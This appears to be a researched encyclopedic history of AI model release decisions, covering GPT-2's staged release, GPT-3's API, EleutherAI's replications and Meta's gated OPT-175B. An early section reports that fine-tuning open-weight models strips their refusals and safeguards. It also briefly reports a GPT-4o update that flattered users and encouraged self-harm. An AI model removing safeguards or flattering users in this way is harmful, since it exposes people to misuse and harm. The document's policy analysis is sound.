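# Major AI model release decisions, from GPT-2 to gpt-oss and after

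## What it means to release a model, and the options a developer has

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A developer that has trained one must decide who else may use it and on what terms. It can publish the model for anyone to download, sell access to it over the internet, share it with chosen researchers or keep it in-house. The choice became a public controversy in February 2019, when the American laboratory OpenAI held back the full version of its model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Since then, developers' choices have ranged from complete secrecy to publishing everything, including the training data.

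### Weights, and what a person can do with them

The main thing a developer publishes or withholds is the model's weights, which are a file of numbers. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, describes weights in a July 2024 report as the values that a model learns during training and that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A model's size is usually measured by how many of these numbers, or parameters, it has, so a 70B model has 70 billion parameters. Training sets their values by running the model over vast amounts of text, cut into fragments called tokens. For leading models, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Anyone who obtains the weights avoids that expense. A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights, and closed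 if the developer keeps them private.

Anyone who has the model file can run it on their own machine or a rented one without the developer knowing. Hospitals and banks have reason to want this, since they need not send confidential records to an outside company. The obstacle is size. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a 175B model takes up 350 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary home computer. Quantisation shrinks the file by storing each weight in fewer bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. Meta's 30B model Muse Glimmer, the subject of SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), would take about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 15 at four. A mixture-of-experts model reduces computation by using only some of its parameters for each piece of text, although the whole file must still be stored. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark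 Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816B total parameters for that model, 42B of them active, and advertises it for use on Apple desktop computers.

Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to alter its behaviour or skills. *Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019) describes one method. The early layers of a neural network tend to capture general features of the data, so the user freezes those and retrains only the last few layers on the new task, which takes far less computing than training from scratch. Users can also prune a model (remove some of its parameters) or merge several models into one, and neither requires new data. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, does not require the stronger model's weights, so a paying customer of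 a closed model can attempt it, though the developer may notice and close the account.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals as well. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and they often add filters that check what goes in and what comes out. The filters are separate programs, which someone running a downloaded model can simply leave out. The refusals are in the weights themselves, but they are not secure there. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. In their view enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards of any model, so that defences can only make the work more onerous. It can also happen by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*,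 a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cite evidence that harmless, commonly used training data can wear the refusals down. (Z.AI publishes open-weight models itself.)

Developers look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. Before an open-weight release, testers have to fine-tune the model for harm as well as try clever questions, because real attackers will be able to fine-tune it too.

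### Why publication is final

Anyone who has downloaded a model can pass it on, so after the first download the developer can no longer control who has it, even if it was published on an ordinary website. The French company Mistral AI published Mixtral 8x7B in 2023 using BitTorrent, a system in which users fetch files from one another and no single party controls the distribution.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases to show the difference this makes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The operator of a closed model can also fix a flaw for every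 user at once, whereas the publisher of an open one can only release a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer's safety evaluation of the original model does not carry over to the altered copies that others make.

The copies made after an open release cannot be recalled, but the number of people who can conveniently use them can still be reduced. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, a public library of models, can delete a file, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, though not to determined ones. NTIA adds that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal takedown requests work. These measures are still much weaker than a recall, so a developer can choose between open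 and closed only until it opens the model.

### From internal use to full publication

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and later writers have mostly used the same scale. Seven positions on it matter for the history of language models.

At the closed end, the developer uses the model internally and shows outsiders at most a paper and some samples. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likens this to a private hedge fund's trading algorithms. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher began this way. The developer keeps complete control unless someone steals the weights, and no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. But nobody else can check the developer's claims, and the published samples may show only the model's best work.

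A hosted product, such as ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, lets the public use a model through the developer's website or app. The developer can record and filter inputs and outputs, and can quickly replace the model. Outside researchers can do little more than compare inputs with outputs.

An application programming interface (API) goes a step further by letting other companies' software send requests to the model, so those companies can build products on it while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can still monitor use, limit the number of requests, cut off a customer, patch the model or retire it. API access can still reveal some information about a model. Solaiman notes that researchers worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by testing them through the API. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service on their own machines, which NTIA lists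 as one way users can get around a closed model's safeguards.

In a gated release, the developer gives the weights themselves only to applicants it approves, and it can bind them by contract. After delivery, the developer has no technical control over the weights and cannot see whether a recipient shares them. Solaiman therefore calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloadable systems, though still somewhat useful as a barrier.

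The next option is to let anyone download the weights under a restrictive licence, which may forbid commercial use or list prohibited purposes. Meta's Llama models are the best-known case. The developer then has only legal control over how the model is used, and NTIA observes that such restrictions can be hard to enforce. The developer can act against a company that openly breaks the terms, but it is unlikely to discover violations by an anonymous user running a copy on a private computer.

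A developer that chooses a permissive licence also gives up most of its legal control. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both borrowed from ordinary software, allow almost any use, including commercial use, and require little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices on copies. The developer still decides what goes into the model before publication and whether to release another.

Full publication adds the training data and the training code, so that others can study what the model learned from and, given enough computing power, train it again. The volunteer group EleutherAI did this with its GPT-Neo and GPT-J models. BigScience, an international research project, did the same with BLOOM, but under a licence that prohibits certain uses. BLOOM's makers therefore published more than Mixtral's did, but they permit fewer uses. Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model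 "open source", though under stricter definitions the term covers only models that come with code, data or both and a licence with few conditions.

Developers can also spread a release over time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) defines staged release as the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage to study the effects. A leak can end a stage early. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

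### What laboratories did before 2019

Until GPT-2, laboratories that trained a notable language model normally published it. OpenAI did so with GPT-1 in June 2018. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists the repository as "Code and model for the paper", under the MIT licence. That November, Google published BERT, a model for tasks such as answering questions about a text. Devlin and Chang (2018) wrote in *Open Sourcing BERT* that anyone could use it to train a first-rate question-answering system in about 30 minutes on one of Google's specialised chips, or in a few hours on a single graphics processor. They expected that most researchers in the field would never need to do pre-training, the expensive first round of training, themselves.

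Other researchers adapted BERT to medical texts (BioBERT) and to tasks that combine pictures and language (ViLBERT). *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) counts 65 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that had studied or experimented on BERT by 2021, around 3 per cent of the total. Google could benefit too, because publishing a model invites outsiders to test and improve the company's techniques.

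AI research was not completely open. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) describe strong norms of sharing in the field, but add that few laboratories always published a working system and that many papers lacked the data or code for a straightforward replication. The reasons were often practical or commercial. Google also said in 2019 that it reviewed research for possible abuse before releasing it. Still, publishing the weights of a trained model was common enough that Varshney and colleagues at Salesforce called OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 "contrary to recent practice".

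### The considerations on each side

The case for publishing weights is mainly about access. Tse and colleagues point out that some safety research, including the study of what goes on inside a model, cannot be done through an API alone. Small firms can compete without paying for the training, and customers who hold the weights do not depend on a supplier who may raise the price or withdraw the product. The case against is that the developer can neither see nor stop misuse, and cannot undo the release. Both concerns are more serious for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Much depends on whether holding a model back works, a question that Whittlestone and Ovadya single out. If another group will soon publish an equivalent, holding back deprives researchers of something and prevents little. If a delay gives people time to build defences, as it often does in computer security,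 holding back may be worth a good deal. NTIA proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models, already published models and other technologies such as search engines make possible. That is a sensible baseline, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions, each acceptable alone, can compound into a large increase.

### The main decisions, 2019–2026

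Sizes are total parameters, for the largest version unless the table gives several. "Weights" means that anyone could download them.

| Date | Model | Developer | Size | Access and licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Nov 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5B | Staged release, ending with weights; MIT |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175B | API access; proprietary |
| March 2021 | GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 2.7B | Weights, data and code; MIT |
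| June 2021 | GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6B | Weights, data and code; Apache 2.0 |
| Feb 2022 | GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | 20B | Weights; Apache 2.0 |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175B | Gated release; non-commercial research licence |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | 176B | Weights, data and code; Responsible AI License |
| Feb 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | 65B | Gated release; non-commercial research licence |
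| Spring 2023 | Falcon 40B | Technology Innovation Institute | 40B | Weights; Apache 2.0 |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | 70B | Weights; Llama 2 licence |
| Sept 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | 7.3B | Weights; Apache 2.0 |
| Dec 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI | 46.7B (12.9B active) | Weights; Apache 2.0 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405B | Weights; Llama 3.1 licence |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671B | Weights; DeepSeek licence, MIT from March 2025 |
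| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 671B | Weights; MIT |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Meta | 400B | Weights; Llama 4 licence |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | 235B | Weights; Apache 2.0 |
| Aug 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | 117B and 20B | Weights; Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta | Undisclosed | Closed; proprietary |
| Aug 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30B | Weights |
| Aug 2026 | Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | 2.4T (trillion; 95B active) | Weights; licence varies by version |
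| Oct 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816B (42B active) | Weights |

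## 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, eight months after publishing GPT-1. GPT-2 had much the same design as GPT-1, but it had more than ten times as many parameters (1.5B) and was trained on more than ten times as much text. OpenAI collected the text from web pages linked on the discussion site Reddit. It kept only links that had at least three points from other users, a rough sign of quality. This produced 8 million pages, about 40 gigabytes of text.

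GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, yet it set records on several language tests without any training specific to them. One was LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, which is hard without following the whole passage. GPT-2 got 63 per cent right, compared with a previous record of 59 per cent and more than 95 per cent for people. It could also answer questions, summarise and translate to some extent, though specialised systems did all of these better.

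GPT-2's prose attracted the most attention. Given an opening about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model continued it as a fluent news story with inconsistent details. Zhang (2019) pointed out in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay for the online magazine The Gradient, that one sentence implies the animals have a single horn and the next gives them four. OpenAI reported that a good sample usually took a few tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit, but results could be poor on technical subjects. The model also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

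### Why OpenAI held the full model back

In February OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2, about 8 per cent of the full size, with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. Its stated reason was concern about language models "being used to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It had in mind misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

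OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It expected few organisations to be able to do so at first, which would give AI researchers some time to discuss what they should publish, as biologists and computer security researchers had long done. OpenAI promised to return to the subject in six months but set no date for releasing the full model.

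### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI announced its plan for a staged release only in May, when it released the second model. Before releasing larger versions, it considered factors including how easily different users could generate coherent text with each size, how soon others would publish an equivalent, what signs of misuse had appeared and how much demand existed for beneficial uses. It also began giving selected researchers access to the two largest versions so they could study them before public release.

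| 2019 | Size | What OpenAI published with it | OpenAI's reasons for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | Technical paper and code for generating text | Gives researchers something to experiment with |
| May | 355M | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detection method | Many groups could already train a model this good |
| August | 774M | Report on the first six months, model agreement for sharing with partners | Research with partners; no misuse seen; useful applications |
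| November | 1.5B | A stronger detector | Little more convincing than 774M; no strong evidence of misuse; helps detection research |

(OpenAI first gave the smaller sizes as 117M, 345M and 762M, and later corrected the counts.)

The sample outputs were a partial substitute for the weights. OpenAI published about 250,000 texts for each model and setting, enough for outsiders to study the full model's writing and train detectors on it. But the samples did not let outsiders fine-tune the model or test it with their own prompts.

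### What the partners found

Four institutions studied the full model under a non-commercial agreement. The University of Oregon looked for bias in GPT-2's output, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether detectors still worked after fine-tuning. When OpenAI explained the final release, it drew most on results from Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies.

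Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people whether they found GPT-2's articles credible. In one group, 72 per cent did, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. OpenAI noted, however, that a person had generated the samples and chosen which to show, to imitate a real disinformation team. Unselected output would presumably have scored lower.

A later Cornell survey compared the model sizes, with 200 respondents for each. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the staged release, gives the results. The average credibility score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M and 6.91 for the 1.5B, so the second doubling in size raised the score much less than the first.

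OpenAI drew different lessons from the two surveys. In August it wrote that the first result, along with similar work elsewhere, made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November the second result made it more inclined to release the full model. The two positions are compatible, because the 774M model was already public by November and the question was how much the full model would add. But if a developer compares each model only with the one before it, small increases can add up to a large one. Both surveys also measured only whether a text seemed credible after one reading, not whether it would change a vote or save a propagandist money.

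Researchers at Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist material. The resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each ideology. Automatic detectors did badly on these texts, although the researchers thought the detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The work showed that an extremist group could adapt the model if it had the weights. The researchers did not examine whether any group wanted to do so, or would gain from it when human-written propaganda was already plentiful.

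### Why 95 per cent detection was not enough

If software could reliably recognise GPT-2's writing, platforms could filter it and publishing the model would matter less. OpenAI therefore built a detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's output from the human-written web pages in its training set. OpenAI reported that the detector detected about 95 per cent of the full model's text when Solaiman and colleagues tested it on 5,000 human texts and 5,000 generated ones.

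The proportions would be very different on the open internet. Suppose that 1 per cent of the texts on a platform are synthetic, and that the detector, which catches 95 per cent of synthetic texts, also wrongly flags 5 per cent of human texts. Out of 10,000 texts, 100 are synthetic, and the detector flags 95 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 human texts. Only 95 of the 590 flagged texts, or about 16 per cent, are synthetic, so a platform that deleted every flagged text would mostly delete human writing.

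This is why OpenAI wrote in August that a detector would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate to be useful in practice. With 99.9 per cent detection and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, about 91 per cent of the flagged texts in the same example would be synthetic. No detector came close to that accuracy, and OpenAI found that fine-tuning the language model lowered detection accuracy further. It recommended combining detectors with human judgement and information about the account that posted a text. Publishing the detector also created a risk, since a propagandist could use it to check which texts would go undetected.

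### The dispute over withholding

The argument had begun within a day of the announcement. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written on 15 February, reported that academic researchers were mostly hostile. They complained that GPT-2 was only a larger version of a known design, and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate publicity. Jeremy Howard, who had helped to develop the methods behind such models, thought the first complaint missed the point, because others had warned of misuse for some time but people took notice only when OpenAI showed what was possible.

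Critics accused OpenAI of hype partly because of how it had handled the announcement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model but not academics, and that the press had then run headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". OpenAI had published a list of possible misuses but no rigorous risk assessment, and nobody else could make one without the model. EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of the decision as "responsible disclosure". In computer security, researchers who find a flaw keep it secret until the software's maker has fixed it, and then publish. But no maker could fix society's vulnerability to fake text, and OpenAI had not said when it would publish the full model.

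VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported that outsiders could not fully verify or replicate GPT-2's results. A researcher writing in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) thought this complaint was overdone, because OpenAI had published hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many tries each showcased sample had taken, which was more than many papers offered. The unselected samples changed the assessment of at least one critic, Zhang, who had first judged GPT-2 by the wrong set. After one of the model's creators corrected the mistake, Zhang acknowledged that the raw output was much closer to the showcased samples. The complaint was still fair for benchmark scores, which samples cannot confirm.

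Zhang's main argument for publication was that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Photoshop did not destroy trust in public life, because everyone learned that pictures could be faked. Zelikman (2019) replied in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, also in The Gradient, that general suspicion of text would do more damage, because people mostly tell each other things in words and use pictures as support. Zelikman worried less about single fake articles than about fake public opinion. When someone flooded a US regulator with bogus comments against net neutrality, they were detectable because their wording was nearly identical. A language model could write any number of comments that all differed.

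Zelikman expected someone to publish an equivalent within months whatever OpenAI did. The defence of withholding was therefore mainly that it would set a precedent and let AI researchers practise such decisions on a model of modest power before they had to make them about a dangerous one. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, made the same case in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said that AI developers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them where none existed. In the same article Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, doubted that the staged release had been useful for GPT-2 itself, which was easy to replicate, but thought it might be useful as a precedent.

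This defence could justify withholding almost anything, since it does not depend on the model being dangerous. EFF also feared that large companies would conclude from the case that secrecy was acceptable, and would then publish less for commercial reasons while citing safety.

### The replications

The most practical objection was that others could build the model themselves. Howard estimated that training it would take about a month and $50,000 of rented computing, or perhaps $100,000 allowing for mistakes. That cost would shut out small organisations but not a government trying to influence another country's election. Howard valued the few months of extra time but feared that withholding the model would leave defenders without the same tools, and he remained undecided.

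Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a copy of the 1.5B-parameter GPT-2 in June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy reported spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. Google supplied the expensive part, its specialised chips, for free through a research programme. Leahy planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to.

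Leahy then decided not to release the copy because it was much weaker than the original. OpenAI had helped evaluate it, and Leahy explained the results in *Addendum*. On LAMBADA its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. Leahy doubted that it was as dangerous as the smallest model OpenAI had already published, but thought that someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one, and that releasing it would undercut the case for restraint. The episode supports both sides of the argument over withholding models. A student had obtained as much computing power as OpenAI had used, but small differences in the training set-up, which OpenAI had not fully described, ruined the result.

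Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University did better, though they had just earned or were completing master's degrees and had no experience in language modelling. In August, after OpenAI had released the 774M model, they published the weights of a 1.5B copy that performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the texts they tried. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, with Google again supplying the computers. It argued that many others could do the same, so delaying release would not stop misuse, and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting text from such models.

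Withholding the full model could not keep the technology away from anyone with moderate resources, as OpenAI had said in February, but it did buy about six months. In August, OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-size model. By 2024, the cost of training a model of GPT-2's class had fallen to around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

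### Grover and the other imitators

Some developers that could have published large models chose not to. Hugging Face, then known for its conversational software, released a demonstration based on GPT-2 in May but decided against releasing a large model. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345M version of its text generator, HAIM, noting that this matched the sizes already public. These choices are the best evidence that OpenAI's example influenced other developers in 2019, although OpenAI kept raising the size limit that both companies were following.

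The most thorough response was *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers et al., 2019), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. The paper introduced Grover, a model with the same architecture and largest size as GPT-2 but trained on news. Grover could write an article to match a given headline, date and newspaper, which gave a propagandist more control than GPT-2 did. Paid workers rated articles for trustworthiness on a three-point scale, giving human-written propaganda an average of 2.19 and Grover's versions of the same stories 2.42.

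The team argued for sharing Grover because it was also the best tool for recognising its own articles. After training on 5,000 of them, a Grover detector could tell them from real news with 92 per cent accuracy, against 73 per cent for the best detectors built on other models. Part of the gap came from size, since the Grover detector was several times larger than its rivals. At equal size (355 million parameters), Grover still scored 79.5 per cent, against 70.1 per cent for GPT-2.

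Two further results complicate the argument for releasing everything. A detector trained on only a few dozen to a few hundred articles from the largest Grover model could reach about 78 per cent accuracy if it also trained on text from a smaller one, so publishing smaller versions first does help defenders. Grover also recognised news articles by the full GPT-2 with 96 per cent accuracy, so defenders could usually detect them without GPT-2's own weights, but they still needed someone to publish a generator of comparable strength.

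The team first published the smaller Grover models and gave the largest to researchers who applied. By July more than 30 teams had it. In *Why We Released Grover* (2019), Rowan Zellers credited OpenAI's staged release as a partial inspiration but criticised OpenAI for initially offering researchers only a weak model while journalists saw the strongest. He was also dissatisfied with Grover's own arrangement, because checking every applicant took a lot of time and the team had invented the rules by itself, so the next group might invent different ones. On 17 September the team let anyone download the largest model. The project's software page, *Grover* (2019), said that several other large models were public by then and that little harm would follow.

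The Brown students built their copy of GPT-2 by modifying Grover's published code, so Grover's release, which was meant partly as a defence against GPT-2, also made GPT-2 easier to reproduce.

### The final release

OpenAI published the weights of the full model in November 2019. Larger language models had appeared since August, so the release changed little about what people could obtain. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release, and that publishing the weights would help research on detecting generated text. It also said that the full model's output was slightly more credible than the 774M model's, and that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code, instructions or actual cases.

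That evidence came mainly from watching online forums. Solaiman and colleagues divided possible attackers into three tiers: people with few skills and little money, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. Members of the first two tiers often discuss their plans in public. OpenAI found that those who talked about misusing GPT-2 mostly lacked the skill to do it, and that interest faded after the first wave of press coverage. State-backed groups, which Howard had worried about most, do not plan on open forums.

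The monitoring was therefore decent evidence that amateurs had not taken up GPT-2 in large numbers, but very weak evidence about governments. It also could not show what people would do with the full model, which OpenAI had not yet published. The 774M version had been out for less than three months. Generated text also leaves few traces. The Middlebury researchers found that detectors miss fine-tuned output, so a competent campaign might look like ordinary human writing. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

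Nine months passed without visible misuse, which could mean either that the delay kept a harmful tool from people who would have used it or that GPT-2 was never good enough to be worth misusing. Zellers took the second view in July, on the grounds that a propagandist would still need a great deal of human labour to keep the model on message. Only an earlier release of the full model could have shown which explanation was right. OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with its next model, GPT-3, which it offered only through an API.

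## 2020–2022: GPT-3 stays behind an API while others build open versions

GPT-3 had 175B parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could often do a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning, which researchers call few-shot learning. OpenAI described the design and training settings in a paper but did not release the weights. On 11 June 2020 it announced an API for approved customers. The service began as a free two-month private trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

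### Why OpenAI sold access instead

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that few organisations could have used the weights, whereas a small business could use an API. OpenAI could also change or end a customer's API access if the model turned out to have harmful uses.

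The second reason supports offering an API but not withholding the weights, since a developer can offer an API and publish the weights too. The other two reasons depend on keeping the weights private. If OpenAI had published GPT-3, rival companies could have hosted it at a lower price, and people could have misused it without OpenAI seeing. The commercial and safety arguments led to the same choice, so the decision alone doesn't show which mattered more to OpenAI.

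OpenAI reviewed each customer's app before it could go live. Reviewers asked who would use it, how its maker would deal with misuse and how open-ended it was. They considered it risky to let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, and safer to limit the length and topic or have a person check the output. OpenAI said it would cut off customers for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Researchers could also apply for access, but by September tens of thousands had applied and OpenAI was giving access to very few at first.

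The best evidence that such controls work came later, from stronger models. In a submission to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The companies could not have done this if the hackers had had their own copies of the weights. OpenAI did not say whether the hackers then moved to other tools.

On 22 September 2020, Microsoft (2020), which had built the supercomputer used to train GPT-3, announced an exclusive licence to use the model in its products and services. OpenAI (2020) did not use the word "exclusive" in its announcement and assured API customers that nothing would change for them. They could still pay for the model's output, but only Microsoft had a licence to the underlying technology. OpenAI's safety reasons for supervising access do not explain why it licensed the technology to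 a single company. The deal also gave both companies a reason to keep the weights private, since publishing them would have made the exclusivity almost worthless.

Other developers followed OpenAI in offering their models through an API. *Publication decisions for large language models*, a study of how GPT-3's technology spread, gives as examples Jurassic-1-Jumbo, from AI21 Labs, and Yuan 1.0, from the Chinese company Inspur. Its author knew of no GPT-3-like model whose weights outsiders could obtain before May 2022.

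### EleutherAI's smaller copies

Connor Leahy built a weak copy of GPT-2 in 2019 and decided not to release it, but in July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI to reproduce GPT-3 in public. The group met on the chat service Discord. Its early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). Nobody was paid, and some volunteers left before finishing their work.

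OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training data, so EleutherAI first assembled its own. The Pile, which it released at the end of 2020, contains about 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, web pages, books, film subtitles and computer code. Meta trained OPT-175B partly on the Pile, and AI21 Labs told EleutherAI that it had used the dataset for Jurassic-1, a closed model.

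EleutherAI's models were much smaller than GPT-3. GPT-Neo, published in March 2021, had 2.7B parameters, about 1.5 per cent as many as GPT-3. GPT-J followed in June with 6B, or 3.4 per cent. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022, after more than a year of work, with 20B, or 11 per cent. Each was the largest publicly available English model of its type when released, apart from an 11B model that performed badly.

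EleutherAI relied on donated computing. Google's research programme, which had also supplied Leahy's GPT-2 project, was one donor, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided the machines for GPT-NeoX-20B. These had 96 Nvidia A100 graphics processors, whereas Meta used 992 A100s to train OPT-175B. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman et al., 2022) explains that searching for the best training settings was not feasible at this size, so the team estimated them from those in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. *Publication decisions for large language models* guesses that using the published settings saved the team about two weeks (range zero to six weeks), and that the team would have finished two months sooner (range one to six months) if OpenAI had also published its training code.

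GPT-NeoX-20B was a good model for its size. Black and colleagues compared it with a 13B model from Meta on 32 tests. GPT-NeoX did better on 22 and worse on four, with no clear difference on the rest. It could also run on two high-end gaming graphics cards, so a university group could afford to experiment with it.

### The argument that open models help safety

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues mainly that publishing such models helps make AI safer. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires the weights, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. EleutherAI considered models the size of GPT-3 safe enough to publish because GPT-3 had been in use without causing a catastrophe. It wanted researchers to learn from them before anyone built more dangerous ones. It said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters,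 because nobody could know what such a system might do.

EleutherAI also argued that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper. The paper showed that enlarging a simple, known design was enough, so any well-funded group could repeat the work. EleutherAI expected nearly all the harm to come from a small minority of highly capable bad actors, who could build their own models. On this view, companies that put a model behind a paid API gain a reputation for safety while giving up little and doing little to prevent harm. Black and colleagues added that the governments and companies able to train large models were far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual.

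EleutherAI's experience counts against part of this. After 19 months, its volunteers had built a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3, so the paper had shown rich companies how to build such a model without making one available to everyone. How much this delay helped depends on who would misuse the model. A state propaganda agency could train or buy one, but a small-time fraudster could not. EleutherAI also had no data behind its 99 per cent figures.

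The argument that open models help research has better support. Black and colleagues list several studies that depended on earlier open models, including work on how models memorise their training data. EleutherAI later shifted towards this kind of research. In *The View from 30,000 Feet*, its leaders wrote that it had needed to train and release models first and was now free to study them. They planned more work on interpretability and alignment for 2023.

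### Meta's gated release of OPT-175B

On 3 May 2022 Meta offered outside researchers the weights of OPT-175B, a model as large as GPT-3. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) argued that paid APIs had limited full research access to a few rich laboratories, which held back work on bias and toxic output. Academics and people in government, civil society and industrial research laboratories could apply for the weights, but the licence prohibited commercial use. Anyone could download the smaller versions, which at first ranged from 125M to 30B parameters, with a 66B version to follow.

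Meta's staff checked each application by hand before sending a download link. They gave priority to people who had published before, had an email address at a university or industrial laboratory, and described their project in detail. Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022), published 12 weeks after the announcement, reported that Meta had received more than 4,500 requests and granted access to 668 organisations and individuals in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. Their projects ranged from protein design to content moderation. Meta gave outsiders far more access to weights than OpenAI had for GPT-3, but its process clearly favoured established researchers over hobbyists like those who had built GPT-Neo.

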